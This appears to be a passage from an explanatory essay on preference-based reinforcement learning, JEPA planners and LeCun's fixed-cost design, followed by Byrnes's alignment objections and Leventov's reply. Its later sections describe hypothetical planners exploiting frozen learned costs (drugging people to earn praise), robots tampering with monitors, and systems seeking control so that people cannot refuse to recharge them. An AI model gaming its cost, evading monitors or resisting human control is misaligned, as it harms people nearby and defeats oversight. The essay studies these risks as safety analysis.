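Another approach is to train one policy that can do many tasks, and use comparisons only to specify which task it should do. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) call their version FB-PbRL in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. FB stands for "forward-backward", a way of learning from recordings that contain no rewards, and PbRL stands for "preference-based reinforcement learning".

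The backward network, B, turns a state into an embedding. The forward network, F, takes a state s, an action a and a task vector z, and returns another embedding. Multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding up the results gives one number, F · B. Training adjusts both networks so that this number is an estimate of how much time the policy for task z will spend in the state given to B after taking action a in state s, with later visits counting for less.

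If the reward is known, a program can calculate the task vector directly. It multiplies each state's embedding by that state's reward and averages the results over the recordings. The total future reward to expect from an action is then

F(s, a, z) · z

and the policy picks the action for which this is highest. Switching to a new task means changing a few hundred numbers instead of training a new policy.

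Comparisons don't supply a reward to put into this calculation, so Yang and colleagues look for the vector that best explains the raters' choices. They average the backward embeddings of the states in each clip to get one embedding, b, for the whole clip. The loss for one comparison is

−log( e^(cos(z, b_preferred)) / ( e^(cos(z, b_preferred)) + e^(cos(z, b_rejected)) ) )

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, with each clip's similarity to the task vector as its score.

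Suppose the preferred clip's embedding is (1, 0) and the rejected clip's is (0, 1). A task vector of (1, 0) points at the preferred clip. The similarities are 1 and 0, so the formula gives the preferred clip a 73% chance of being chosen. The best vector of length one is (0.71, −0.71), which also points away from the rejected clip. The similarities become 0.71 and −0.71, a difference of 1.41, which raises the predicted chance to 80%. No vector could raise it above 88%, because two similarities can differ by at most 2. With real data, the vector also has to be a compromise between all the comparisons.

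The task vector in Yang and colleagues' method is a very small reward model, although they say the method does without one. Their derivation assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in a state's backward embedding, and the task vector in effect supplies the weights. A policy trained with DPO similarly contains a reward model.

The researchers can stop after finding the vector, or fine-tune the two networks and the policy along with it. They compared the fine-tuned version with five other methods that learn from comparisons and recordings. Each had 2,000 comparisons, which a program generated from the true reward. The figures are averages over four tasks for each simulated body:

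| Simulated body | Best of the other methods | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 847 |
| Point mass | 337 | 571 |

Finding the vector without fine-tuning gave an average score of 533 on the walker, so pretraining and the vector accounted for much of the improvement there. It scored only 69 on the point mass. Fine-tuning with a separate Bradley-Terry reward model also worked less well, scoring 714 on the quadruped instead of 847.

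The recordings came from programs that had explored at random or with curiosity-driven methods, not from experts. Yang and colleagues say that such poor data severely limited the other methods, so the gap might be smaller with better recordings.

Cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%, though the team measured this just on the quadruped. FB-PbRL also still beat the other methods on the quadruped when a fifth of the answers were wrong.

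The results with real human comparisons were mixed. In two tests with a simulated robot hand that turns a pen, FB-PbRL scored 70 against 76 for an earlier method, DPPO, in the first and 89 against 75 in the second. In a button-pressing test, it succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 70% for another method, LiRE. Only the 14-point lead in the second pen test is larger than the variation between training runs. Human comparisons can therefore train such a system, but the large advantage in the table comes from tests with simulated raters.

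Comparisons can't supply information that the recordings lack, as one failure on the point mass task shows. In this task, a dot has to move to one of four corners. For the bottom right corner, FB-PbRL scored 6, while the best of the other methods scored 78. The dot hardly ever visits that corner in the recordings, and short clips from the rest of the area give little information about it. In a related test, the original forward-backward method scored only 236 for this corner even with the true rewards.

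FB-PbRL combines comparisons with reinforcement learning in a system that doesn't generate text or images, so it is closer to RLHF than the planners are. It isn't a JEPA, because its networks learn how often a policy will visit each state instead of predicting the next embedding. It also doesn't plan, because its policy picks each action without a search.

### Preferences that nobody expressed

TD-JEPA (2025) combines a JEPA with a policy that takes a task vector. Yang and colleagues' search could probably choose that vector too, although they didn't test this. *TwinJEPA* (You and Du, 2026) builds on TD-JEPA differently, using preferences to change the embeddings.

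Their program searches recordings for two moments when the state was nearly the same but the actions differed. It then tries various goals taken from the recordings and keeps the one that makes the two actions' rewards differ most. The action with the higher reward becomes the "preferred" one. During training, one small extra network learns to predict which action is preferred, and another learns to predict the difference in reward. This encourages the encoder to represent whatever makes one action better than another. The finished system doesn't use the extra networks.

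Average results improved on every benchmark when the system received exact state measurements instead of images, but the size of the gain varied widely. Neither extra network was consistently more useful than the other.

No person expressed these preferences. When the program picks a goal because it separates two actions, that goal may be one nobody would set. TwinJEPA therefore isn't evidence about human feedback, despite its vocabulary.

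It does support the idea that comparisons can improve a JEPA's embeddings, and *Progress-JEPA* adds evidence that better embeddings help with planning. When Bai and Xiong used the order of steps to train the encoder but planned with ordinary distance, success at moving a cube with a robot arm rose from 68.0% to 82.2%. A planner that chooses plans by distance will choose different ones if the embeddings change, even though the formula for distance stays the same.

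People's answers could shape the embeddings, as the odd-one-out judgements did for image encoders. RAPL comes close, since it trained a robot's encoder on rankings of videos, but it has no JEPA to predict the results of candidate actions.

### LeCun's case for fixed costs

LeCun's own design relies much less on human feedback. Dawid and LeCun summarise the 2022 version as having a cost with two parts. The first part, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as pain or hunger. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also includes violations of hard-coded rules of behaviour in this cost. The second part, the critic, is a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun (2022) also uses the critic to set subgoals.

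Culture, norms and other people influence such a system by changing the critic. Human comparisons could be used to train the critic, but it would still be predicting a cost that somebody had already fixed.

The design differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because the system has its cost function from the start. It can evaluate a plan against that function by running the world model, without carrying the plan out. LeCun has advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning. He would use reinforcement learning only to correct the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted.

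In the 2024 lecture, LeCun added guardrails, which are fixed costs meant to keep the system safe. The planner minimises the task cost of the final state plus the guardrail costs of every state along the way. Suppose a robot can carry a hot pan across a kitchen by a short route, which finishes the task perfectly but passes close to a child. The short route has a task cost of 0 and a guardrail cost of 5. A longer route has a task cost of 1 and no guardrail cost. The totals are 5 and 1, so the robot takes the longer route.

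LeCun describes this as safety "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning makes a chatbot less likely to give a bad reply, but training can't cover every unusual prompt. A planner can check every plan against the guardrails before it acts, even in situations nobody foresaw.

This is an advantage, but the check depends on accurate predictions. If the world model doesn't predict that the child will step forward, or if the embedding doesn't represent the child, the guardrail adds no penalty to the short route. The guardrail is also one term in a sum, so a large enough benefit to the task could outweigh it unless the designer makes it an absolute limit.

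Somebody also has to create the guardrails. An engineer can write a cost function for excessive force, heat or a low battery, because sensors can measure them. Whether a person nearby is distressed has no such sensor and, like the goals that led researchers to RLHF, is easier to recognise than to write down. The obvious solution is to train a network on people's judgements and then freeze it. LeCun's 2024 list of unsolved problems includes learning the cost function and preventing bad plans where the world model is unreliable.

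### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that freezing a learned cost would not make such a system safe. LeCun's paper discusses kindness in only a few phrases, for example as a low cost for seeing joy in people nearby, so Byrnes had to guess how someone might build it.

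In this version, people watch video from a robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether anyone nearby is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings. The developers then freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost. The objection applies to ratings as well as comparisons because both produce a learned score.

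In one of Byrnes's examples, a robot straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin so that they continually thank it. This scene might score nearly perfectly for company, joy and praise, and zero for pain. The raters would be horrified by it, but they never saw a frame like it.

Byrnes identifies two ways learning could fail to carry over to new situations. First, the frozen network learned from ordinary scenes but has to score very different ones. Byrnes imagines a system that edits films of happy people and finds that some strange visual texture raises the score. Second, the critic has to estimate the long-term cost of plans that nobody has tried. If it greatly underestimates the cost of one peculiar plan, a search through a huge number of plans may well find that plan.

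Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments are good evidence that a frozen score can fail, because new policies found loopholes in the frozen reward models. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable so that the system can't drift towards bad behaviour, but freezing it also rules out the new human judgements that could close such loopholes.

Like planning, best-of-n sampling searches for the best score without training a policy, and overoptimization still occurs. Replacing a trained policy with search therefore doesn't remove the problem.

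Current planners provide weaker evidence. LeWorldModel chooses between short series of movements, so its plans have little room to be bizarre. The learned cost in *Progress-JEPA* produced worse plans on Push-T, but perhaps only because the cost lacked detail. Bai and Xiong didn't show that the search was exploiting errors in the cost.

The critic's failure is harder to assess because LeWorldModel doesn't have a critic. In LeCun's design the critic keeps learning, so experience would correct some of its mistakes, but only after the system had acted on them. That may be too late for a robot carrying a hot pan.

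One possible safeguard is to penalize plans that lead to unfamiliar states, which would serve a similar purpose to the KL penalty. Byrnes sees some promise in the idea but thinks the obvious versions would stop the system from learning new things or doing research. This objection is strong for the very capable systems Byrnes has in mind, but it matters much less for a robot that clears tables, where an unfamiliar plan is usually a bad one.

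Byrnes also argues that these systems would be motivated to escape human control. If a low battery raises a system's cost and people might refuse to recharge it, a plan that prevents them from refusing has a lower expected cost. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives. LeCun has answered such fears by saying that intelligence doesn't go with a desire to dominate, but Byrnes's argument requires only a cost that the system can keep low more easily when it has more control.

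The argument does require a world model that can predict how people will react, and a search broad enough to consider deceiving them, whereas LeWorldModel can predict where a block will slide. Experiments with planners like this can test whether a search exploits a learned cost, but they can't show whether a much more capable planner would seek power.

### Leventov's reply

In the discussion below Byrnes's essay, a reader objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's embeddings, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the learned score generalize to new scenes, but pointed out that people can't easily label embeddings they don't understand. The encoder would also keep learning, so the same embedding could come to represent something else while the frozen cost still scored it as before.

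Developers can partly solve the labelling problem by having people judge the video and training the cost on the matching embeddings. The changing embeddings are a more serious problem for LeCun's design. A developer would have to freeze the encoder as well, or give up the fixed cost by retraining it whenever the encoder changed.

Roman Leventov, who had commented on drafts of the essay, replied that "fixed" need only mean changing very slowly. He argued that the more abstract parts of the world model should also change slowly, perhaps hardly at all over five years, so that the cost module, the safety checks and people's understanding could keep up. Separate networks, he suggested, could translate the embeddings into text for people to inspect. Updating the world model more slowly would reduce the problem of changing embeddings, but it conflicts with LeCun's aim of building systems that adapt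 quickly to new situations.

Leventov also proposed a monitor called an Altruism Controller. It would record how much social costs, such as other people's unhappiness, and practical costs, such as power and resources, usually influence the system's plans. A robot might reasonably choose its arm movements to save energy, but it should decide what to do all day based on the effect on people. If practical costs had an unusually large influence on a plan, or if the situation was completely new, the system would stop and reconsider at a higher level.

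The monitor could catch a robot that had started to prioritise its battery over the people around it. It would be less useful in the heroin example, because that plan gets its low cost from the social terms, and a record of their influence would make the plan look unusually kind. Only the check for new situations might catch it, and that check needs a reliable way to tell dangerous novelty from harmless novelty. Penalising unfamiliar states has the same difficulty.

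Leventov accepts that the monitor could fail or the robot could tamper with it, and points out that RLHF doesn't guarantee safety either. Another suggestion was to add parts to the critic that judge whether a plan meets human standards in ethics, science and other fields. Byrnes answered that even if only one person's opinion counted, he would have no idea what code to write. His criticism is fair, because the suggestion includes no method for training a network to recognise plans that meet those standards.

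Researchers could test part of this dispute now by training a JEPA planner's cost function on human comparisons, letting the planner search through more and more plans, and asking people to judge what the robot does. If Byrnes is right about learned costs, the predicted cost will keep falling after people stop seeing improvement.
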